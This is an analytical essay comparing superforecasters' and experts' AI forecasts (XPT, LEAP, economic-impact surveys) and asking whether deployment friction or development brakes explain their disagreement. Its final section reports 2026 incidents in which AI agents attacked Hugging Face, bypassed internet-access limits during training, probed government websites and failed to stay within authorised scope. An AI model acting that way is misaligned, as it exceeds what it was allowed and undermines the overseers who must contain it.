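Some of the XPT forecasts about AI have now resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group gave to the actual results on four tests: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects; QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts; and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025.

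| Result that occurred | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Chance of a brake needed to explain the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 57% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 71% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 54% |
| Gold at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 73% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The test results surprised both groups, but superforecasters more than AI experts. Slow deployment can't explain this difference, because a laboratory can run the tests on its own machines without a customer or a permit. Only something that slowed or stopped work on better models could have delayed the results.

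The last column of the table tests that possibility by assuming that the two groups had the same view of the technology, that the experts allowed for no brakes, and that any brake would have prevented the result completely. Superforecasters must then have seen a 73% chance of a brake to give 2.3% where the experts gave 8.6%. For the other tests, the chance must have been 54% to 71%. It is very hard to believe that anyone in 2022 thought a halt to AI development within three years was more likely than not. A 32% chance of an indefinite halt would have been enough to produce the entire 14-year gap, and hardly any of the published arguments mention any halt. So the difference on these four questions almost certainly comes from what the groups expected the technology to do.

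It is less clear how much we can infer from this about the arrival date. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But they aren't independent, because the same improvement in language models led to all four. Treated as one event, they favour the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. XPT also had few AI specialists, so the experts' figures may depend on a handful of people.

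Being wrong about the current state of AI is also different from being wrong about its pace. Someone who didn't know how good the best unpublished models already were would forecast low scores for 2025, just as the superforecasters' spending figure was too low on the day they gave it. If they were two years behind on the news but otherwise agreed with the experts, their date for advanced AI would be about two years later, far short of the 14-year gap. A forecaster may also be wrong about test scores and still be right that high scores won't lead quickly to advanced AI. Several XPT teams thought larger versions of current systems wouldn't lead there quickly.

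Superforecasters' caution served them better elsewhere. On the 38 resolved questions as a whole, the best and worst XPT groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart in accuracy. Both were too optimistic about green technology, but the experts were more so:

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable power, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
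| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Permits, subsidies and construction times affect both of these outcomes but barely affect a mathematics test. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts in both cases. That looks more like a general doubt about fast technical change than a special concern with laws and institutions. The doubt was justified for hydrogen but not for AI.

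A separate experiment found a similar pattern for AI. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023, and both experts and superforecasters underestimated the scores. Superforecasters from Hypermind, a forecasting company, missed by the widest margins. But Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting site open to anyone, were among the best calibrated, so generalists don't necessarily underestimate AI.

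The tendency to underestimate also doesn't seem to be permanent. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts with the results on five tests. On FrontierMath the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, which asks AI to fix real software faults (88% forecast, 80.9% actual). Their largest underestimate was on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks (62% forecast, 82% actual). Forecasting one year ahead is easier than forecasting three, and these figures don't separate superforecasters from experts. But they fit with the change in LEAP, where superforecasters' expectations rose towards the experts' between 2025 and 2026.

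That change is some evidence for the technical explanation, because better test scores give forecasters good reason to revise a belief that AI will be difficult to develop, and much less reason to revise a belief that regulators will step in. But superforecasters may also have changed their minds about regulators, since no government halted AI development in those same years, and the test scores don't show how much each revision contributed to the change.

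## Deployment friction: from capable AI to economic change

AI systems can pass harder tests every year without changing how most people work. Superforecasters who now expect better technology may still expect its economic effects to come late, because firms, regulators and workers have to adapt first. The XPT follow-up survey allows a rough check of this, since the organisers asked the same people about AGI and about a jump in world output. A longer survey published in 2026 allows a better check, because forecasters had to assume a level of AI capability before predicting its economic effects.

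### From AGI to explosive growth

Hadshar reports the follow-up answers shown below. AGI meant cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound change, and TAI meant a year in which world output exceeded its previous record by more than 15%. An economy growing at 15% a year doubles in about five years, while one growing at 3% takes about 23.

| Median answer | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
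|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 25% | 20% |
| TAI by 2070 | 3.75% | 16% | 15% |
| TAI forecast divided by AGI forecast | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| World output rises more than 15% in a year, by 2100 | 3% | 10% | 5% |
| People answering | 78 | 58–59 | 23 |

The third row roughly indicates how readily each group thinks AGI would lead to explosive growth. The experts' TAI forecast is 4.3 times the superforecasters' because their AGI forecast is 1.9 times as high and their ratio of TAI to AGI is 2.2 times as high. On a logarithmic scale, about 55% of the difference arises between AGI and explosive growth, and the rest before AGI. The share after AGI is about 69% when superforecasters are compared with AI experts alone.

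Deployment friction could therefore matter a good deal, but it would still leave a wide gap. If superforecasters kept their 13% for AGI but adopted the experts' ratio of TAI to AGI, they would put TAI at about 8%, half the experts' figure.

### What the ratios can hide

A ratio of two medians may not describe anyone in the group. Suppose three people give AGI chances of 5%, 13% and 60%, and TAI chances of 5%, 1% and 50%, in the same order. The median TAI chance (5%) divided by the median AGI chance (13%) is 0.38. The three people's own ratios are 1, 0.08 and 0.83, and their median is 0.83.

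The two definitions also overlap. World output could jump because of AI that falls short of AGI, so the ratio isn't strictly the chance of explosive growth once AGI exists. And since AGI could mean a profound transformation, some people may have allowed for slow adoption when they answered the AGI question, in which case the 45% already includes a little of the friction.

The inconsistency between the answers for 2070 and 2100 is a bigger problem. It is largest among the AI experts, who gave the jump in output a 15% chance by 2070 and only 5% by 2100. The survey didn't pay for accuracy, and the label "transformative AI" may have made people think about AI instead of growth rates. Replacing the TAI forecasts with the answers for 2100 lowers the AI experts' ratio to 0.25, almost the same as the superforecasters' 0.23, and cuts the share of the gap that arises after AGI from 69% to 16%. For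 all experts, the share falls only from 55% to 46%. The result for all experts is therefore fairly stable, but the result for AI experts depends on which of two nearly identical questions is used.

The answers for 2100 are also evidence against the version of the friction explanation in which explosive growth always follows AGI after a fixed delay. If the chance of AGI builds up evenly from 2022 to 2070, the superforecasters' ratio implies a delay of about 34 years, against 17 for all experts. If the chance grows with the square of the time elapsed, and so is concentrated in the later decades, the delays are about 22 and 10 years. Either way, the superforecasters' probability of explosive growth by 2100 should have been nearly as high as the 13% they gave for AGI by 2070. They gave 3%, almost the same as in the tournament, so most of them evidently doubted that such growth would happen at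 all.

Friction that slows adoption can also prevent TAI as the survey defined it, because the 15% threshold measures how fast the economy grows. If AI eventually made the world economy ten times larger and the gains arrived over 15 years, growth would average nearly 17% a year. If the same gains arrived over 40 years, growth would average about 6% and might never come close to the threshold in any year.

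Other reasons to doubt explosive growth have nothing to do with adoption. If AI makes legal advice almost free but can't build houses, people will spend more of their income on houses, and the pace of building will limit growth in the whole economy. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Shortages of energy and raw materials, or a catastrophe after AGI, may also prevent explosive growth. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for explosive growth and put its probability by 2100 at only about 50%, assuming that someone develops AI capable of replacing most human labour. Their estimate lies between the superforecasters' ratio and the experts', so neither group's doubts look unreasonable.

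### A survey that fixes the technology

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems by giving forecasters three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030 and asking what would happen to the American economy under each. The survey for this Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Respondents took about eight hours on average and could revise inconsistent answers.

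After screening, the sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The paper counts both the company staff and the policy researchers as "AI experts", so this group isn't comparable with the XPT's AI experts. Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey, compared with about 70% of superforecasters (38 of 54). Karger and colleagues adjusted the economists' results for experience and region, but the AI experts who answered may not be typical.

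- **Slow progress:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- **Rapid progress:** AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks, reduces years of research to months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

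In the scenarios, an ability counts only if AI can use it as cheaply and reliably as a human professional. According to the instructions, the scenarios describe what AI can do, and regulation, social norms or slow integration could delay its use. Respondents could therefore take AI's abilities up to 2030 as given and consider these delays separately.

| Median, except the first row (average) | Superforecasters | AI experts | Economists |
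|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress by 2030 | 12.6% | 16.1% | 14.0% |
| US growth a year, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| The same, after rapid progress | 4.0% | 5.3% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or seeking work, 2050 | 58.2% | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| The same, after rapid progress | 54.6% | 54.0% | 55.0% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI, 2050, after slow progress | 20% | 22% | 25% |
| The same, after rapid progress | 33% | 60% | 62% |

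No group expected growth close to 15%, even after rapid progress. The economists' 3.5% is below the American average of about 4% from 1951 to 1973. Among AI experts, the median 90th-percentile forecast for the late 2040s was 9.3%, although a quarter of them put theirs at 15.9% or more. Five-year growth in one country is a different measure from growth in a single record year for the world. Still, these answers suggest that the 0.75 ratio from 2022 came more from that survey's wording than from a settled view among people who work on AI.

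Economists expected less growth after rapid AI progress than superforecasters did, and they gave a lower probability to growth above 10% in that scenario. If superforecasters had a general habit of allowing extra time for slow institutions, their forecast would have been the lowest, but the lowest came from the economists, who specialize in how economies absorb technology.

### Do superforecasters expect less use of AI?

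The last two rows of the table give the strongest sign that superforecasters expect more friction. The three groups gave similar forecasts for the share of work hours assisted by AI after slow progress. After rapid progress, economists and AI experts expected that share to be about two and a half times as high, while superforecasters expected it to be only about two-thirds higher. All three groups were assuming the same technology in 2030, so slow adoption is the obvious explanation.

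Other answers make that explanation less certain. If AI progressed rapidly, superforecasters expected it to use 19.5% of American electricity in 2050, the same share as AI experts did, and they expected about as many people to leave the workforce. Someone who expected companies to leave capable AI unused would be unlikely to forecast either. Some superforecasters may have thought AI would do many jobs without a human worker, which would leave no human hours in those jobs for AI to assist. The sample is also small. The middle half of the 35 superforecasters gave answers from 20% to 67.5% for AI-assisted work hours, a range that includes the AI experts' median.

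The reasons people gave for their growth forecasts point the same way. Karger and colleagues used language models to tag these reasons and checked the results by hand. Economists most often explained modest growth by friction, in the form of slow and uneven adoption. They compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to show up in productivity figures. Superforecasters relied chiefly on past growth rates, which weren't a leading reason for any other group.

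The base rate of economic growth may already reflect slow adoption. Electricity and computers both spread slowly, and American growth stayed within a few percentage points of its usual rate throughout. A forecaster who expects growth to stay in that range is assuming that companies will take a long time to adopt AI, whether or not they mention it. But the survey displayed past data prominently beside each question, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this may have kept forecasts too close to historical rates.

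### Disagreement about AI or about the economy

The economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how good AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing the total variance in each group's forecasts into four parts. This is the result for average growth in 2025–2029:

| Source of variance | Economists | Superforecasters |
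|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 83.1% |
| Disagreement between people about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 10.8% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% | 5.6% |
| Disagreement between people about which scenario will occur | 0.3% | 0.5% |

Disagreement about how a given level of AI would affect growth was about 50 times as large as disagreement about which level AI would reach among economists, and about 20 times as large among superforecasters. The pattern was similar for employment, inequality and incomes.

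The method somewhat exaggerates the contrast because Karger and colleagues combined the slow and moderate scenarios, so a dispute about which is likelier can count as a dispute about economics. About two-thirds of the economists' 16.1% comes from that combined category, but the remaining 5.6% or so is still many times larger than 0.3%. The result also follows partly from the forecasts themselves, because disagreement about whether rapid progress will happen can't matter much if even rapid progress adds only about a point to growth.

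These figures describe disagreements within each group and don't explain why superforecasters differ from experts. A shorter version of the survey, which LEAP ran in February and March 2026, compares the groups more directly. Superforecasters and computer scientists had almost identical expectations for AI in 2030. The 55 superforecasters gave median chances of 26%, 54% and 15% to slow, moderate and rapid progress, and the 51 computer scientists gave 25%, 51% and 15%. But if progress was rapid, superforecasters expected economic growth of 3.4% a year in the late 2040s, while computer scientists expected 5.5%. Superforecasters also expected 55.8% of adults to be working or seeking work in 2050, compared with the computer scientists' 50%.

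The friction explanation predicts this pattern of the same technology with a smaller economic effect. The pattern doesn't prove the explanation, because the scenarios stop at 2030 and the computer scientists may expect AI to improve more during the following 20 years. They may also know less about how rarely growth in a rich country exceeds 5%. The LEAP economists gave 4%, closer to the superforecasters than to the computer scientists. On economic effects, the clearest division in 2026 was between people who build or study AI systems and everyone else, including other experts.

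### The dispute over how fast AI spreads

Emphasis on friction doesn't separate generalists from experts, because some of the strongest believers in friction study AI systems. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow adoption in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes the essay at length and disputes it.

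Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, for example in criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. A major reason is safety, because it is hard to anticipate how a complex model will behave outside its tests. A tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Regulators add checks on medical devices and other high-risk products.

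Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that developers can learn some things only from real use. A chess program can play millions of games against itself in hours, but developers have to show that a driverless car works on easier roads before moving to slightly harder ones, a process that has taken more than two decades. Testing drugs or economic policies on people is slow for the same reason. Because AI's benefits and risks come mainly from its use, they think their argument would hold however fast the underlying methods improved.

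The AI Futures Project replies that these examples come from the most cautious institutions, while the boldest users will determine how fast AI is adopted. Doctors consulted ChatGPT without waiting for a hospital to approve a sepsis tool, and 76% of doctors in one survey used the chatbot for clinical decisions. In another survey, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. People can use a chatbot much as they would use an assistant, without a committee's approval or a new computer system.

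Such surveys show how many people use AI, but not how much they use it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The study estimated the resulting productivity gain at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, or about 25% for each assisted hour. At that rate, output per hour would rise by about 8% if AI assisted 33% of work hours in 2050, as the superforecasters predict, and by 15% if it assisted 60%, as the AI experts predict. Spread over 25 years, the difference is about a quarter of a percentage point of growth a year, far less than the 1.3-point gap between the two groups' growth forecasts after rapid progress. Most of that gap must therefore come from what forecasters think AI will accomplish, not from how many hours they think people will use it.

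The AI Futures Project argues that hours of use are a poor measure because a few users matter more than the rest. AI companies can adopt their own systems immediately, with little regulation, and use them to build better ones. Governments and armed forces come next. The project concedes that factories and robots face more barriers. Rapid adoption inside an AI company could speed up research enormously, but a 15% rise in world output would also require changes in construction, farming and transport, where those barriers are greatest.

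Its strongest argument is that AI can speed its own adoption. A company that wants to use computers has to hire technicians and security specialists, buy software and retrain its staff. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, points out that a sufficiently capable AI could do that work itself and start the day after the company signed a contract. The AI Futures Project adds that once AI is much more capable than people, it could also help persuade officials to remove red tape.

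The diffusion gap is the time from AI that can do most knowledge work to its use in half of those jobs. Alexander's median for it is ten years, but he gives a 25% chance of less than three. He says personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most jobs. He attributes almost all the probability of a gap longer than ten years to regulation, but notes that regulation has delayed even the driverless-taxi company Waymo by only about five years. His estimate isn't independent support for the AI Futures Project, since he mostly defers to its dates for AGI.

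Whether AI can speed its own adoption depends on how capable it becomes. Alexander's median time from AI that can do most knowledge work to AI that surpasses the best human experts is four years, which is shorter than his median for adoption. So he expects far better systems to arrive while companies are still introducing the earlier ones. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that improvement in the real world takes decades, those systems won't arrive in time to speed adoption. A disagreement that seems to be about institutions can therefore come from a disagreement about technology.

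### Which forecasts friction can explain

Deployment friction can explain part of the disagreement over explosive growth. It can probably explain most of the disagreement between superforecasters and computer scientists who agree about AI in 2030 but not about its economic effects. It may also be why superforecasters rated AI slightly lower, on average, on the Technological Richter Scale. Even in these cases, it is hard to distinguish doubts about how soon people would use capable AI from doubts about whether it would greatly increase output.

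Deployment friction can explain little of the difference over AGI by 2070, and almost none of the difference over test scores or over when a system will exist, regardless of whether it is deployed. It also does not explain the 2026 AGI dates, where the superforecasters' median was earlier than the experts'.

Suppose two forecasters agree that AI able to do most knowledge work will exist in 2046, but one expects it to take ten years to spread to half of those jobs and the other, by analogy with personal computers, expects 20. Their dates for AI reaching half of those jobs would differ by ten years, which is most of the XPT gap. But the XPT question was when a system would pass four tests, and both forecasters would give the same year for that.

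## Whether the groups forecast the brakes themselves differently

A brake big enough to explain the 14-year gap would have to slow the building of AI, and governments are an obvious source of one. In LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panellists forecast when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would first take the step of "restricting the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds", as the Forecasting Research Institute describes it.

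The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance by 2030. The median expert also gave a 25% chance by 2028 and a 75% chance by 2034. The institute's summary includes no such range for superforecasters and no date for the public, so superforecasters may have been more or less divided than experts even though the medians were equal.

Panellists who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. They also cited Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission ask developers to restrict or withdraw a model and was due to take effect in August 2026. Panellists who expected a late restriction argued that companies' own restraint makes state action unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate a product's use rather than its launch. Both arguments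 are about how institutions behave, but the superforecasters' median did not differ from the experts', as it should have if superforecasters had a special instinct about institutions.

### What an even chance does to a date

The summary gives no forecast of how long a restriction would last. Holding a model back for six weeks of tests and banning every model of its size for ten years would both count, so two people who agree on the chance of a restriction could still disagree about the delay. But by the formula for turning a brake into years, superforecasters who saw a 50% chance would have to expect a delay of about 23 years, and experts none, to reproduce the 14-year gap of 2022. Dividing 14 by 0.5 gives 28 years, which is too high because a median moves by roughly the chance times the length only when the delay is short.

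A moderate disagreement about the chance of a restriction would not have moved the dates much either. Suppose a restriction would keep AGI off the market for five years. In the experts' Wave 8 forecast, which has a median of 2050, a 40% chance of the restriction would make the median about two years later, and a 60% chance would make it about three years later. A 20-point disagreement, far larger than the gap between the two groups' median estimates of that chance, would separate their dates by only about a year.

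The event is also easier to trigger than a worldwide delay, because one government is enough. A model that Europe blocked could still go on sale in the United States, which would satisfy LEAP's definition of AGI as a commercially available system. Leading companies have already sometimes launched models late in the EU and UK, or not at all, according to *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report from the research organisation GovAI on 375 releases between June 2018 and May 2026.

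### Other forecasts in which a brake would show

If forecasters expected a brake, their answers to several other LEAP questions would reflect it, because the outcomes depend on permits, approvals or customers. The first three waves, described by Murphy and colleagues, included questions on driverless cars and drugs. The fourth, summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, had questions on data centres and very small companies.

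| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% date for a restriction on a model's first release | 2030 | 2030 | Not given |
| Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Driverless cars' share of US ride-hailing trips, 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| AI-discovered drugs' share of sales of recently approved drugs, 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
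| Capacity of very large data centres, end of 2030 | 92 GW | 86 GW | 83 GW |
| Three companies with five or fewer staff are each worth $10 billion | 2032 | 2033 | 2031 |

The forecasts for driverless cars best support the brake explanation. The median superforecaster's 25th-to-75th percentile range for 2030 was 4% to 20%, while the median expert's was 8% to 35%. If one person were picked at random from each group, the expert would be 37 percentage points more likely than the superforecaster to have given the higher figure.

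Superforecasters expected the share of trips to grow from 0.27% at the end of 2024 to 8% six years later, which means doubling about every 15 months. At that pace it would reach 20%, the experts' forecast, in another 20 months. Superforecasters therefore expected roughly the same growth as experts, less than two years later. The lag could be longer if growth slows as the cars move into cities where driving is harder, but that would be partly a technical delay.

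The drug forecasts are a better test of whether superforecasters expect slower regulators than AI experts do. LEAP counted only drugs discovered with AI methods available after 2022, and told panellists that a drug had recently taken 10.5 years on average to go from the first human trials to approval, so sales in 2030 would depend mostly on unusually quick trials and approvals. Murphy and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups for 2030. They found one only for 2040, when superforecasters expected these drugs to have a larger share of sales.

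Data centres need land, power and planning permission, and local residents can oppose them. Very large ones had 36 GW of capacity in 2024. Experts expected them to add 56 GW by the end of 2030, and superforecasters expected 50 GW. The institute calls the two forecasts statistically indistinguishable. The two groups' dates for very small companies worth $10 billion, which would need AI to do the work of a large staff, were also only a year apart.

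Superforecasters gave a higher chance than experts of a major AI accident or attack, which might prompt new laws. Some panellists doubted that AI would cause a global catastrophe partly because they thought earlier, smaller disasters would lead governments to act. Both groups gave an even chance that a major accident or attack, if it happened, would come by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives about a 31% chance of one by 2035 for experts and 35% for superforecasters, a difference too small to matter for arrival dates.

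The closest evidence on societal resistance comes from Wave 8, in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years. About 70% of superforecasters expected it to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public. Superforecasters were also less likely to think AI would make people worse at forming personal relationships (51%, compared with 68% of experts and 67% of the public).

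These opinions are about whether AI will do good, and someone can think it will while expecting voters to oppose it. But they make it harder to portray superforecasters as the group that expects public resistance. The public is more sceptical, and its views could slow AI whatever either group of forecasters thinks of them.

### The brakes of 2026

On 12 June, two days after the Wave 9 survey closed, the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The directive did not count for the LEAP question because Anthropic had already released both models.

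Over the next four months, companies did more than governments to hold AI back. These are the main cases up to early October:

| Month | What stopped | Who decided | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US government, by legal order | About 18 days for Fable 5 |
| August | OpenAI's training of its latest models for deployment | OpenAI | Two weeks |
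| August | OpenAI's largest planned training run | OpenAI | Until 28 August |
| August | External release of Anthropic's "Model 2" | Anthropic | No release planned |
| September | OpenAI's remaining training of its most capable models, and their use with tools | OpenAI | Until it has more safeguards |
| September | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | No fixed end |

OpenAI's August pause came after its own AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) describes the pause, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) gives the date when the largest run could go ahead.

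OpenAI paused training of its top models in September after an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The Associated Press linked the pause instead to agents probing US government websites in the summer, and reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Sentinel, which monitors large-scale risks, reported that Anthropic considers Model 2 more powerful than Mythos and uses it but has not released it.

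The June directive was the only legal order in the table. Companies made all the other decisions themselves and could reverse them without permission. That fits the argument of the panellists who expected a late government restriction, since a government has less reason to block a model that its maker has already held back. Unlike OpenAI's pauses, a law would bind every developer in its territory.

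Company pauses are also partly technical. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not work as intended, and the remedy may be better engineering. A forecaster who gave a late date in 2022 because they thought reliable AI would be hard to build could count this as a technical delay, while one who expected companies to become more cautious could count it as a development brake. Nobody can say how many of the lost weeks belong to each explanation.

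### Weeks for a product and years for a milestone

A pause at one company delays a milestone only if that company would otherwise have reached it first and can't make up the time. During the pause, its researchers can prepare data, write software or study the last model, while rivals keep working. In August, the month of OpenAI's first pause, xAI released Grok 4.6, which Sentinel judged significantly better than earlier Grok models.

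Withholding a finished model wouldn't delay the XPT milestone, which didn't require a launch. It wouldn't necessarily delay the software milestone either, since METR measured a preview of Mythos in May. But LEAP's AGI milestone requires a product on sale, so routinely withholding the best models would delay that date even if the technology arrived on time.

The XPT experts' median forecast put advanced AI 24 years of work away. If every developer in the world lost two weeks in each of those years, it would arrive about one year late. A 14-year delay would require all of them to lose about 19 weeks a year for 38 years. The 2026 pauses fell far short of that, even at OpenAI, where they were most frequent.

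Short pauses could still delay development by more than the time they last. Each one may add checks that slow every later training run, and the incident that caused it may prompt a reaction from frightened investors or legislators. OpenAI's second pause was broader than its first and had no fixed end, so the trend within that company was towards longer interruptions. But safeguards that work would remove a reason for the next pause. Four months of events is too little evidence to tell which effect is stronger.

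### What each side can claim

Someone who gave a late date in 2022 because they expected resistance to AI can fairly say that the resistance is real. Few of the published XPT arguments mentioned a deliberate slowdown, yet within four years the US government had cut off foreign users from two leading models, and one of the largest developers had twice stopped training its best systems. An indefinite halt seemed remote in 2022 but is now easier to imagine.

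Someone who gave an early date can argue that these brakes came because the technology was ahead of schedule. A company that pauses training because its agents can break into other organisations' systems could not have had that problem with the models of 2022. If brakes usually follow capability in this way, they will tend to come after the early milestones and before the later ones, so they would delay widespread use or a jump in world output more than they would delay the first system to pass a set of tests.

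Neither reply favours superforecasters over experts. In May and June 2026 the two groups gave the same date for a government restriction, and nobody asked them in 2022 about voluntary pauses. Superforecasters would deserve credit for foreseeing the pauses only if their rationales had mentioned this risk more often than the experts' did or given it more weight, and the published rationales do not show this. The pauses may change what both groups forecast next. If the institute repeats the Wave 9 question and also asks how long a restriction would last, the answers could show a disagreement even if both groups give the same 50% forecast.
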